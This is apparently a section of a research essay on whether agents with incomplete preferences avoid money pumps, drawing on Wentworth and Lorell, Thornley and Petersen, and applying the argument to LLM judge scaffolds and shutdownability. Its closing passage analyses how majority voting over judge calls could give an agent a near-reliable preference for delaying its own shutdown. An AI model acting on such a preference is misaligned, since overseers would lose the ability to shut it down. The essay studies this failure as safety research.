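An agent may have reasons to get rid of its inconsistencies, and the usual argument for this relies on money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it a cent to switch to C, another to switch to B and a third to switch back to A. The agent prefers to make each trade, but it ends up with A again and three cents less.

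Incomplete preferences allow a weaker kind of money pump. Suppose an agent prefers Y+ to Y but has no preference between X and either of them. It might trade Y+ for X and then X for Y, although its preferences don't require either trade. The sequential challenge in the last section made both trades in a quarter of runs.

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a trade only if both like it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John ranks anchovy below both, and David ranks it above both. If they hold a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a trade for anchovy. If they hold anchovy, David vetoes a trade for pepperoni. Both could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they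 get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. The contract also gives the pair a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that designers can't rely on incomplete preferences for shutdownability unless they find a way around this argument.

The argument applies directly to a scaffold that replaces its current plan only when a safety judge and a cost judge both approve, because such a scaffold is a committee of the same kind.

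In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the pair loses out because its veto rule ignores future trades. An agent could instead reject any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its rankings and better by at least one. It would then avoid the pump without completing its preferences. Wentworth answers that this requires the agent to know which trades it will be offered. Thornley responds that an agent can treat uncertain future offers as lotteries, and that an agent unaware of a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences. But Thornley concedes that an agent following this rule might be indifferent to completing its preferences, so nothing would stop it from doing so.

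Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a formal version of Thornley's position. At each step, the agent looks at the plans it now finds acceptable and picks one that wasn't strictly worse than any of the others at an earlier step. An agent that follows this rule and uses backward induction never ends up with an option strictly worse than another it could have had, even under uncertainty. The result assumes that the agent has no cycle of weak preferences containing a strict one, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a cyclic judge. A judge with a threshold meets the assumption if its flipped verdicts count as missing preferences, but not if they count as ties, because Y, X and Y+ then form a cycle of that kind.

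Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete. A section written with Eric Chen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay before it set off. When an agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices can restrict its later ones. Petersen proves that this effect is limited in cases without chance events, so some sets of options always remain unranked.

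A tournament scaffold usually starts each comparison with a fresh prompt, so it lacks the foresight and memory these rules require. It could get part of the benefit by keeping a list of rejected plans. Before accepting Y, it would compare Y with Y+, which it had already rejected, and refuse Y because Y+ wins in both orders. The agent would then carry out Y+ in half its runs, X in the other half, and Y in none. It would still have no preference between X and Y+.

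The inconsistencies can disappear without the agent noticing its own losses. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer or a training process could complete an agent's preferences in advance, and Thornley accepts that this might happen. Developers of tournament scaffolds already do this when they average verdicts over both orders, take majority votes, delete verdicts that create cycles and fit a single score to each plan. They do it because position bias and random error make the agent choose worse plans.

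The same repairs could also remove a gap that the developer intended. Suppose a developer trains a judge to have no preference about when the agent shuts down, and the judge picks the plan with later shutdown in 60% of calls. By Thornley's definition, the judge lacks a preference. But if the scaffold takes a majority of 101 independent calls, the scaffold picks later shutdown 98% of the time, and the agent has something close to a reliable preference for staying on.
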